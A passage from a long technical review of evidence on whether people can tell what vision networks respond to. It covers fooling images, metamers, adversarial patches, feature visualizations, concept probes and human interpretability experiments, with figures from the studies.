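The dots covered less than 4% of the pixels. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static.

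To make the ImageNet network harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues retrained it with the fooling images as an extra class. Its median confidence for new patterns fell from 88% to 12%. The same method failed for a network that classifies handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. In the 2025 experiments, retraining lowered AlexNet's median confidence for patterns only from 91% to 84%. With a longer search, the dots still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks.

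Many current systems use an encoder instead of a classifier with fixed classes. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system picks the class whose embedding is most similar. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) placed coloured dots on a white picture to match chosen ImageNet classes in two such encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. The chosen class came first out of 1,000 for 94% of the pictures with OpenCLIP and 86% with DINOv3, although the dots changed less than 1% of the numbers in the picture. In OpenCLIP, the dot pictures on average matched the caption "a photo of a ..." for their class more closely than real photographs of that class did. The same number of random dots did no better than chance. Neither of these two studies tested the large models that give written answers to questions about pictures.

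The dots seem to be specific to one network. Those made for one OpenCLIP encoder matched the chosen class only 1% of the time in another version of OpenCLIP, and mild compression or a small crop made most of them fail. The 2015 patterns transferred to other networks more often. A second network with the same design but different random starting values gave about 64% of them the same top label, and a network with a different design did so for about 20%. A pattern with red stitching contains something that several networks have learned to use, so it is a better guide than the dots to what might go wrong with photographs.

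### Different pictures with the same activations

Unlike the dots and the baseball, which show what a network responds to, a model metamer shows what it ignores. A metamer is a synthetic image that gives almost the same activations as a particular photograph at a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations matched. All later layers also match, since they calculate only from that layer, and the network gives both images the same label.

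Feather and colleagues showed metamers from ten vision networks to two groups of just over 20 people, who chose among 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers well but were close to chance (about 6%) on those from the last layers, which the networks recognised as easily as the original photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Training networks on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, which had raised shape bias, did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, though people still recognised the late metamers less well than photographs.

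Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, so much of what a network ignores is specific to it. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers that matched several networks at once, and groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable late-layer metamers. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural but scored low on recognition. The study used networks rather than people to test recognition. This is a reasonable substitute, because Feather and colleagues had found that recognition by other networks closely tracks recognition by people, but it does not replace a test with people.

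*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a similar gap in altered photographs. After the strongest alteration, ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet pictures stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of CLIP, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to 33%. An equal amount of random noise lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 61%.

Metamers are informative mainly when people cannot recognise them, which shows that the network ignores differences that matter to people. Feather and colleagues write that recognisable metamers are a result that "on its own reveals little", because a program that just copied its input would also have recognisable metamers.

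### From a strange patch to a traffic light

An image that fools a network is more informative if someone can identify the part that fooled it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to look for such parts in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They adjusted the generator's internal numbers until it produced patches that made a ResNet-50 misclassify many photographs of one class as another, even when the patches were pasted in random places. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the patches tended to contain shapes that people could describe. For example, the patches that changed the network's answer from "bee" to "fly" contained coloured circles.

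The circles might still have been a coincidence, and the effect might have come from a pattern in the patch that nobody noticed. Casper and colleagues checked this with a copy-paste test. They pasted a natural photograph of a traffic light, which has the suspected cue, into a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. The photograph had not gone through the optimisation that produced the patches, so a hidden pattern from that process cannot explain the result.

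Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most pairs of classes and displayed the six source images, out of 50, on which the chosen patch worked best. These examples show that combining bees and traffic lights can fool the network, but not how often it does so in general.

Two results limit the idea that a network adds up the evidence for each class. As a baseline, Casper and colleagues pasted small photographs of the target class into other pictures. These patches gave the target class an average probability of only 0.24%, even though a photograph of a fly should be good evidence for "fly". This is compatible with addition if the small photograph adds too little to overtake the main object, but it means that people cannot judge how much a patch contributes by how clearly they recognise it. The second result is harder to reconcile with simple addition. When Gupta and colleagues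 (2026) gradually blended a dotted picture into a photograph of the same class, the similarity to that class often dropped sharply before it recovered, although both pictures had scored well on their own. Addition is a good description of how a convolutional network combines separate parts at its last layer, but it poorly describes what happens when overlapping pictures pass through all the layers of an encoder.

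### Three questions in "it looks wrong"

A reviewer who says that a composite looks wrong may mean that no camera could have taken it, that the network's answer to it should not count, or that nothing like it will come up in practice. These claims need different evidence. People can judge whether the image is plausible by looking at it. Only running the network with and without the suspicious part can show whether that part changes the answer. Whether the cue will come up in practice depends on where the classifier will be used and who will supply its pictures.

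| Image | Plausible? | Moves the network? | Will the cue occur in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball pasted beside a grey whale | No | Yes | The ball hardly ever, similar red and white patterns perhaps |
| Optimised dots on a white picture | No | Yes, usually only one network | Not by accident |
| Small photograph of the target class, pasted in | No | Hardly | Yes, wherever two objects share a picture |
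| Printed word on an object, for CLIP | Yes | It can | Yes |

The last row concerns encoders trained on pictures with captions. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, visible text can activate text-like features in CLIP's image encoder and compete with the rest of the picture in determining the final score. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) describes added text as pushing an image towards the meaning of the words, sometimes so far that the model assigns it a class that matches neither the object nor the text. A jar with the wrong label looks plausible, so a reviewer who checks only for plausibility would pass it.

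### When an impossible image matters

There are serious reasons to ignore the baseball. A classifier built for whale survey photographs needs to be right about those photographs, and none of them will have a baseball pasted in. Every classifier fails on some absurd input, so one such failure hardly distinguishes a good classifier from a bad one. Animals can be fooled too. Casper and colleagues mention the ringlet butterfly, whose eyespots stun its predators.

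This argument works for the optimised dots, provided that nobody is trying to deceive the system. The dots have no effect on most other networks and rarely survive compression, and random dots don't have the same effect. If the claim under review covers only ordinary photographs, neither the optimised dots nor metamers that look like noise refute it.

It works less well for the baseball, because a red and white pattern, rather than the ball itself, probably changed the network's answer. A red and white buoy beside a whale could supply a similar pattern in an ordinary photograph. Misleading cues also occur in nature. Casper and colleagues show a photograph of a mimic octopus, which imitates the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and ResNet-50 labels it a sea snake. When a cue can appear in real pictures, an impossible composite may be the easiest way to discover that the network uses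 it.

The composite still does not establish that the buoy would have the same effect. Contributions depend on the rest of the picture, and Casper and colleagues found that the patches that make a network label a bee as a fly differ from those that make it label a traffic light as a fly. Testing the buoy would require comparing the network's errors on whale photographs with and without buoys, much as researchers test a suspected spurious feature on photographs that show only that feature. In Carter and colleagues' weakest example, pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan shifted the answer towards "wok" less than pasting in the baseball shifted the answer for the whale, even though noodles in a frying pan are an everyday sight.

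Impossible images also matter if someone may supply them on purpose. Casper and colleagues printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine everyday objects. The network gave the patch's target class an average of 31%. Even the fragile dots are a risk for a search engine that accepts uploaded files, because an attacker can choose the exact file and may know the encoder.

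From implausibility alone, a reviewer can infer that a picture is probably unlike the training data, and that good results on ordinary test images are a poor guide to the network's answer. The reviewer can't infer whether the picture changes that answer, or whether its odd part is responsible. Reviewers who discarded implausible composites before running the network would discard the whale with the baseball and never learn that the network uses the same detector for stitching and teeth.

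## Whether the visible content is what the network responds to

The second premise of the argument for verification is that the network responds to what the reviewer sees. This can be false even when the image contains an object anyone would recognise.

### A crane that scores as a pufferfish

Casper and colleagues, whose patches made a network label bees as flies, also trained some patches to look like something other than the class they push the network towards. The researchers judged that one of these clearly depicts a crane, and the network also labels it a crane when it fills the whole image. When the same patch is shrunk and pasted into other photographs, it pushes the network towards "pufferfish". A reviewer who concluded that the network confuses cranes with pufferfish would probably be wrong.

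The researchers doubt that the disguise is complete, because the patch's patterning and colouring resemble a pufferfish's. They suggest that shrinking the patch weakens the fine detail of the crane and lets the pufferfish pattern stand out. But they add that recognising features of a class is a very different task for someone who already knows which class to look for. A reviewer usually sees the network's answer beside the image, and may then find something pufferfish-like in the patch whether or not that feature influenced the answer. The researchers judged the disguises by eye and with a second network's labels, so it remains unclear how other people would describe the patch.

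Images synthesised to represent a class can also miss a cue that affects the network's label. Pasting in a traffic light made the network label a bee as a fly, but Casper and colleagues found little resembling a traffic light in images they synthesised to maximise the score for "fly". A blue object made the network label an Indian elephant as an African one, yet the synthesised images of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. The researchers think this may be because synthesised images show what is typical of a class in general, while a pasted patch shows what changes the network's label for photographs of one other class.

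### Where a readable image gets its content

Some methods make synthesised images look natural by using a generator trained on photographs, but the generator can add content of its own. If a unit responds only to tabby fur, a generator that has rarely produced fur without a cat may also add eyes, ears and whiskers, and people will read the result as "cat". *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) calls this a key drawback of generators, because it is unclear which content comes from the network under study and which from the generator.

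Their own method, VITAL, uses no generator. It starts from noise and adjusts the image until its activations inside the network resemble those of real reference pictures. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs. For a unit inside the network, they are 50 small crops that strongly activate it. In each channel, the method sorts the new image's activations from weakest to strongest, does the same for each reference, and averages the references' sorted lists. It then computes

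L = (1/n) Σ_k (z_k − r_k)²,

where z_k is the k-th weakest of the n activations in the new image and r_k is the average k-th weakest in the references. If the new image has activations of 5, 1 and 3, and the references average 0, 2 and 4, the formula pairs 1 with 0, 3 with 2, and 5 with 4, so L is 1. The computer changes the pixels to lower the total over all channels in several layers.

The formula discourages the repetition common in older visualizations, because an image that repeats one pattern in every corner has too many strong activations. But it ignores where those activations occur. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, the matching loses local detail and gave one Persian cat an unrealistic structure, and people found complex scenes, such as an ambulance, harder to interpret.

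### What people's ratings of VITAL measure

In one study, 58 participants understood VITAL's images much better than those of older methods. They rated how well an image of a class reflected a given word, and how well an image for an inner unit reflected the crops that activate it. In the hardest task, they described an image in their own words without knowing the class, and a program compared the meaning of their description with the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. In a second study, 42 people answered questions about inner units with 95% accuracy using VITAL's images and 89% using images from MACO, the best older method for such units.

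These results show that people can recognize what the images depict, but not that the network responds to the same content. A photograph of a candle would get the highest score for "candle" without containing any information about the network. The comparison with crops has a similar weakness, because VITAL builds its images to match the statistics of such crops.

Görgün and colleagues also measured how often two networks gave the images their intended class: the ResNet-50 for which they had made the images, and CLIP, which can serve as a rough stand-in for an outside viewer.

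| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard optimisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| VITAL, 5 references from outside the class | 100% | 61.0% |
| VITAL, 10 references from outside the class | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| VITAL, 20 references from outside the class | 99.9% | 47.3% |

ResNet-50 gives the intended answer equally often for images from VITAL and from DeepInversion, which optimises the class score directly, but CLIP recognises more than twice as many of VITAL's images. That is close to the 69.1% of real photographs that CLIP recognises. In the last three rows, as the researchers added photographs from outside the class to VITAL's references, ResNet-50's answers hardly changed, while CLIP recognised fewer and fewer of the images. At least part of what makes the images readable must therefore come from the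 choice of reference photographs, and ResNet-50 doesn't need that part to give the intended answer.

VITAL's matching uses only the network's own activations, so information the network has discarded cannot shape the image. But a network can detect grass without using it for a given answer. Görgün and colleagues found channels that were active on a picture's background, although only the ear mattered to the unit they were studying. For inner units, they therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, which removes much of the irrelevant background.

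For whole classes, they normally leave this weighting out. When they added it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of its spore print. The supplement describes leaving it out as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness, since people also use parts such as the stem to understand the object. A person who saw the unweighted image would reasonably assume that the stem counts towards "agaric", but by this analysis it doesn't. The weights are estimates, and a more direct test would be to remove the stem from photographs and measure the score.

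### Whether visualizations and photographs activate the same units

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the standard method of feature visualization by tracking which units its synthetic images activate throughout a network. They reasoned that if such an image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do.

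They visualized units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. At every layer, they compared the activations for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a visualization of the same class. Their measure was the rank correlation between the two sets of activations. They then rescaled the results:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

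Here s_vis is the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_diff the similarity between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.34, 0.50 and 0.30, for example, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

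The average score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, because an image can have odd colours or edges and still show a cat. But scores stayed low into the middle layers that researchers usually describe as detecting parts of objects. Photographs of one class also tend to share backgrounds, so a perfect picture of the object alone might score below 1. That would hardly explain a score near 0. The rise in later layers is weak evidence for the method, because the optimisation was designed to activate a unit in the last layer.

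Geirhos and colleagues present the check as a necessary condition, so an image that passes may still mislead. They applied it to one network and one method. VITAL's images would probably score better because VITAL matches activations at several layers, but that matching would also make a good score less informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Someone with access to a network can also alter it to make its visualizations misleading with little change in its accuracy on photographs.

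### What the strongest image leaves open

Even a perfect visualization would leave most of a unit's behaviour undetermined. Geirhos and colleagues prove this by treating a unit as a function f that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. Someone who understands the unit should be able to use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

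A guess that an image's activation is halfway between the maximum and minimum is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that, for several broad families of functions, including trained neural networks, no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For every function in such a family, there is another with the same visualization for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that the visualization can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

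A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose images differ only in how much cow (c) and how much grass (g) they show, each from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

f₁ = 0.9c + 0.1g

f₂ = 0.1c + 0.9g

Two units could both have an activation of 1 for a full view of a cow on grass and 0 for an image with neither, which would make their visualizations identical. For a cow in the desert, the first might have an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The visualization shows both the cow and the grass at full strength, so a viewer can't tell from it which one each unit mainly responds to.

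Guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, for example that f is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input. If f changes slowly enough between similar images, and someone knows how slowly, a visualization can at least show whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the units of trained networks are usually this hard to predict. They also assume that the two extreme images are the only information available, whereas in the example, someone could settle the question by measuring the response to the cow in the desert.

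### Making new images of a named cue

Such a measurement turns an interpretation into a prediction that can fail. Someone names the cue that seems to matter, makes or finds new images with and without it, and measures how much the unit's activation or the class score changes. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automate part of this for units in the layer before the last:

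1. Select. They keep units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median, and take 20 images that strongly activate each one.
2. Hypothesise. They crop these images to the region where the unit is most active and group similar crops. CLIP then chooses two phrases from a fixed list to describe each group.
3. Verify. An image generator makes new pictures from each phrase. The activation rate is the proportion of them that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary test photographs do.

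For one unit in a ResNet-18, the images that activated it most made both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" look like reasonable descriptions. New pictures of the coat had an activation rate of 98%, compared with 26% for the beards, a difference that the original images had not revealed.

On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best older method. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method discards every phrase whose rate is below the initial average and averages only the rest. Without the verification step, the rate was 72.9%, so that step accounts for almost half of the advantage.

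A more serious limitation is that the test uses only images with the cue. If a unit responds to grass, and the generator puts most of its cows on grass, the phrase "cow" will get a high activation rate. Images of cows without grass and of grass without cows would expose the mistake. The generated pictures may also differ from the photographs the network normally receives. On a network trained on satellite images, the average rate fell to 75.5%, though the older method reached only 43.2%.

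A strong activation doesn't show that a unit affects the network's answer. To test for an effect, Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals.

### Probes that score well on the wrong cue

Comparing images with and without a cue is useful only if they don't differ in another relevant way. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows how easily ordinary photographs fail to meet this condition. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. It calculates v · z + b, where z is the list of activations, v is a list of weights and b is a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. Researchers then often treat the direction v as the network's representation of the concept.

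For each of 148 concepts, such as "car" and "horse", the researchers trained a probe on 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to detect photographs that the first had wrongly accepted as containing the concept. The second "horse" probe therefore had no horses in its training set. On new photographs with and without the concept, the first probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

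The two probes for a concept also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects found in the same rooms, was 0.44. A large part of a standard probe's accuracy can therefore come from things that appear alongside the concept.

In this case, looking revealed something that the accuracy figure had hidden. Images synthesised for the standard "car" probe contained road and vegetation. With u for the direction of the deliberately wrong probe, and both directions scaled to length 1, the researchers removed the part that the two had in common:

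v′ = v − (u · v)u.

The road and vegetation then became much less prominent. For "building", maps of the regions that contributed to the probe's answer often highlighted the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that this was hard to see in other visualizations.

The standard probes had still learned something about their concepts. The researchers calculated that a small step along the "dog" probe's direction would raise the scores of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. A probe can thus combine the intended cue with several wrong ones and still get a respectable score on every test that doesn't separate them.

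### Descriptions that predict activation

Scores for written descriptions have the same weakness if the test images don't separate the cues. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, have a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, describe what activates a feature. GPT-4.1 then receives only the description and decides for each of up to 200 new images whether it applies. The researchers compare its answers with whether the feature is active. They summarise the agreement as

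F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of active images that it finds. Random answers would score 50%.

For features from sparse autoencoders, the best scores for descriptions were about 67% on synthetic faces, 70% on tissue samples and 71% on satellite images. In a check with known facial attributes, the automatic descriptions scored 85.2% and the true names 88.2%. The true names scored below 100% because the direction inside the network doesn't match the attribute perfectly. The lower scores for autoencoder features mean that many descriptions only roughly predict when a feature will be active.

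The experiments also show why the images that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. One feature for weakly stained tissue may be most active on empty slides, which contain neither stain nor tissue. On tissue samples, descriptions based on the most extreme images scored 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for those based on a wider range.

Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of images meant to differ only in the feature, and showed them to the model that writes the descriptions. Using these pairs instead of random comparison images raised the score from 65.9% to 67.2% on faces, where someone can add or remove glasses. It lowered the score from 68.4% to 60.5% on tissue and from 69.6% to 65.2% on satellite images. The researchers point out that it is unclear what an image of open water should show once the water is removed.

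### Changing one attribute at a time

The scores for descriptions measure prediction, not cause, which pairs of original and edited images test more directly. Klotz and colleagues built two sets of these pairs. An image editor changes one attribute of a photographed bird in the first set, such as turning a plain belly striped, and removes one kind of object from a scene in the second. On real photographs, a program finds the autoencoder features whose activity best matches people's labels for each attribute.

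A matched set of features counts as active if at least one of its members is. The set scores +1 for a pair if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. Suppose the edits make 100 plain bellies striped. If the "striped" features switch on in 40 pairs and off in 10, their average is 0.3. If the "plain" features switch off in 30 pairs and on in 10, their average is −0.2. The final score is then 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5.

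Agreement with labels did not reliably predict the score for response to edits. For one common type of autoencoder tested on birds, agreement improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the autoencoders tested on object removal, the two measures were almost uncorrelated under most ways of matching features to objects, and negatively correlated when each object was matched to only one feature.

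The quality of the edits depended heavily on human inspection. In the object-removal set, 2,504 pairs passed an automatic check, but the researchers inspected them all and rejected 903 (36.1%), mostly because part of the object remained. For the birds, people reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. In a later blind review of 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7%, so roughly one edit in ten in the bird set may be faulty.

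An edit can also change something nobody notices. Klotz and colleagues therefore checked the features matched to attributes the edit should not have changed, and found them stable.

### Whether looking or measuring does the verifying

| Procedure | What suggests the description | Who checks the test images | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | CLIP, from a fixed list | No human check in the procedure | Share of generated images that strongly activate the unit |
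| Meissen and colleagues | A multimodal language model | No human check in the procedure | Agreement between predicted and actual activity |
| Klotz and colleagues | Human labels, matched by a program | A classifier, then some of the researchers | Change in activity after an edit |

All three procedures use a measurement to determine whether the description is right, and two of them don't need a person to look at anything. Where people do look, as with the edited pairs, they judge by eye whether the belly is really striped and the bird is otherwise the same, but the researchers find out whether the stripes activate the feature by recording the network's activations.

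Looking at images is still the usual way to discover a cue nobody had thought to test, such as the road in the images for "car". A test covers only the cues someone has named, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot match a concept missing from the labels. A feature that responds correctly to every edited belly could also respond to a kind of branch that striped birds tend to sit on, and the test would not reveal this unless someone suspected the branch and edited it too.

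## How well people interpret a network's features in experiments

The third premise of the argument for verification is that reviewers can recognise what they see and notice when it is wrong. To do this for a network's features, they must be able to tell what a feature responds to from the images that activate it strongly. Since 2020, researchers have tested this ability by showing people such images and asking them to predict how the feature will respond to something new.

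### Choosing between two photographs

In the first of these experiments, Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They also showed two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and asked which one strongly activated the channel. Guessing would have been right half the time. The reference images were natural exemplars in some trials and feature visualizations in others, and some trials had no reference images.

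The ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and 82% with visualizations, and were close to chance without reference images. Their correct answers were also more confident with natural exemplars, and 3.7 seconds faster on average. The difference in accuracy was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly in 91% of trials with natural exemplars and 72% with visualizations. People familiar with convolutional networks did not do significantly better than laypeople.

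Natural exemplars might seem to have an unfair advantage, because participants were choosing between photographs that were also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural photographs are what people mainly want explained. This is a fair answer if the goal is to predict a network's behaviour, but participants can match photographs to photographs without knowing which part the channel responds to. If all nine exemplars show dogs on lawns, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog on a lawn without knowing whether the channel responds to the ears, the fur or the grass.

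The researchers used photographs from the extremes of each channel's range to learn how well people could do at best. They add that participants' correct answers often surprised them, for reasons they could not explain.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues expected synthesised images to separate what causes a channel to activate from what only correlates with its activation. If so, the images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and put a square of uniform colour on each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants then chose the copy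 they thought activated the channel more.

Fifty people recruited online did the task in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with visualizations, and between 66% and 67% with natural exemplars (ordinary photographs) and two other kinds of reference image. Visualizations helped, but no more than the photographs did. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

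The 60% shows how much people can guess about a network without any information about the channel. A fixed rule of choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible was right 63% of the time. To see what the reference images added, one can compare the gain with the room that was left for it:

gain = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the accuracy with the images and c the accuracy without them. For the visualizations, this is (0.67 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.18. The images took people less than a fifth of the way from what they could already guess to a perfect score.

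The squares may have made the task harder, because their fixed size meant they could not cover exactly the part that mattered. People tended to do better when the effects of the two squares differed more. Results also varied widely between channels. One that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, but for most channels people were near chance or just above it. The two experiments are too different to compare 92% with 67% directly, but they suggest that people find it easier to see which photographs belong together than to say which part of a photograph a channel is responding to. A reviewer needs to identify that part to tell a cow detector from a grass detector.

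### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets led to better scores, although larger networks might have been easier to interpret because they have more units to divide their features among. They repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, and kept the 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses that passed their quality checks. For every network, people were right about 80% of the time with natural exemplars and less often with visualizations. Two of the newest designs scored below GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

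For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by keeping the same natural exemplars but having people choose between photographs from slightly less extreme points in each unit's range. At the 99th percentile, for example, a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of others do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and in a similar test with visualizations on one network, it fell close to chance. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not reliably easy to interpret at less extreme points.

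This would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its peak and something else at slightly lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) consider that unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But activations can taper smoothly even when a unit responds to a mixture of things. Meissen and colleagues' feature for weakly stained tissue is a possible example, since it may be most active on slides with no tissue at all. Whatever its cause, the result matters for reviewing composites because they aren't chosen to activate a unit as strongly as possible. To know how the network handles a cow pasted onto sand, a reviewer needs to understand the unit's ordinary responses as well as its strongest ones.

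The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Local vs Distributed Representations* that people can sometimes choose the right photograph without understanding the feature. In one trial, the images that activated a neuron least made it obvious that the neuron did not detect monkeys. A participant could therefore rule out a photograph of a monkey, even though it was hard to say what the other nine images had in common.

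Two years later, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, measured how much this helps. It replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the feature's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show almost nothing about what the feature responds to, so people relying on them should have been right only 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and with 2,480 and 1,840 trials respectively, neither result is likely to be luck.

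In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues (2026) argue that this ranking reverses when each network is compared with its own baseline, because ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. But the reversal depends on measuring improvement by subtraction. The gain formula, which accounts for a higher baseline leaving less room to improve, gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for the transformer, practically a tie. The control is better evidence that the task cannot rank networks than that the transformer is easier to interpret.

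A baseline above 50% also changes what the earlier scores mean. For ResNet-50, an accuracy of 83% was a little over half of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, rather than the two thirds it would be if the baseline were 50%. People had still learned a good deal from the strongly activating images. Nobody has measured the same baseline for Borowski and colleagues' experiment, but it may have been above 50% there too, because three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Elimination can't account for the whole advantage of natural exemplars in that experiment, however, because when participants saw a single strongly activating image and nothing to contrast it with, they still did better with a natural exemplar (73%) than with a visualization (64%).

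### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues (2026) designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They used sparse autoencoders to find features near the end of six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs from across ImageNet's categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to each model's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

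For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine natural exemplars, and a heatmap of each exemplar that marked where the feature was active. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A heatmap of that photograph, which participants did not see, determined the score. Let p be the share of the heatmap that is no hotter than the clicked point, and let m be the same share for a point of average heat. The score is

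s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest point scores 1. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the heatmap is cooler than average. A click on a point hotter than 95% of the heatmap then scores 0.875. If the activity is spread out and only half of the heatmap is cooler than average, the same click scores 0.95. With the raw percentage as the score, both clicks would get 0.95.

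Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, which is a convention. In the first example, clicks scattered evenly over the photograph would average only 0.35. But a participant who always clicked on the main object might score well above 0.5 without understanding anything, because features that contribute a lot to the model's answer probably often lie on that object. The researchers warned participants that the target might not be about the main object, but the formula does not correct for those who clicked there anyway.

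In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To measure plausibility, the researchers used CLIP to compare each description with small crops from the nine exemplars, taken where the feature was most active. These scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, the researchers used a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same feature.

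### What the six models scored

ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, trained on very large datasets for many later uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. ViT-S is smaller than the other five models, which are similar in size. The pointing scores below are multiplied by 100.

| | Pointing | Pointing, second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
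|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People's pointing scores were well above 50 for every model, and ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. But the pointing scores depend on the heatmaps, which are estimates of where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The exact ranking of the models is therefore less certain than the finding that people can point to features.

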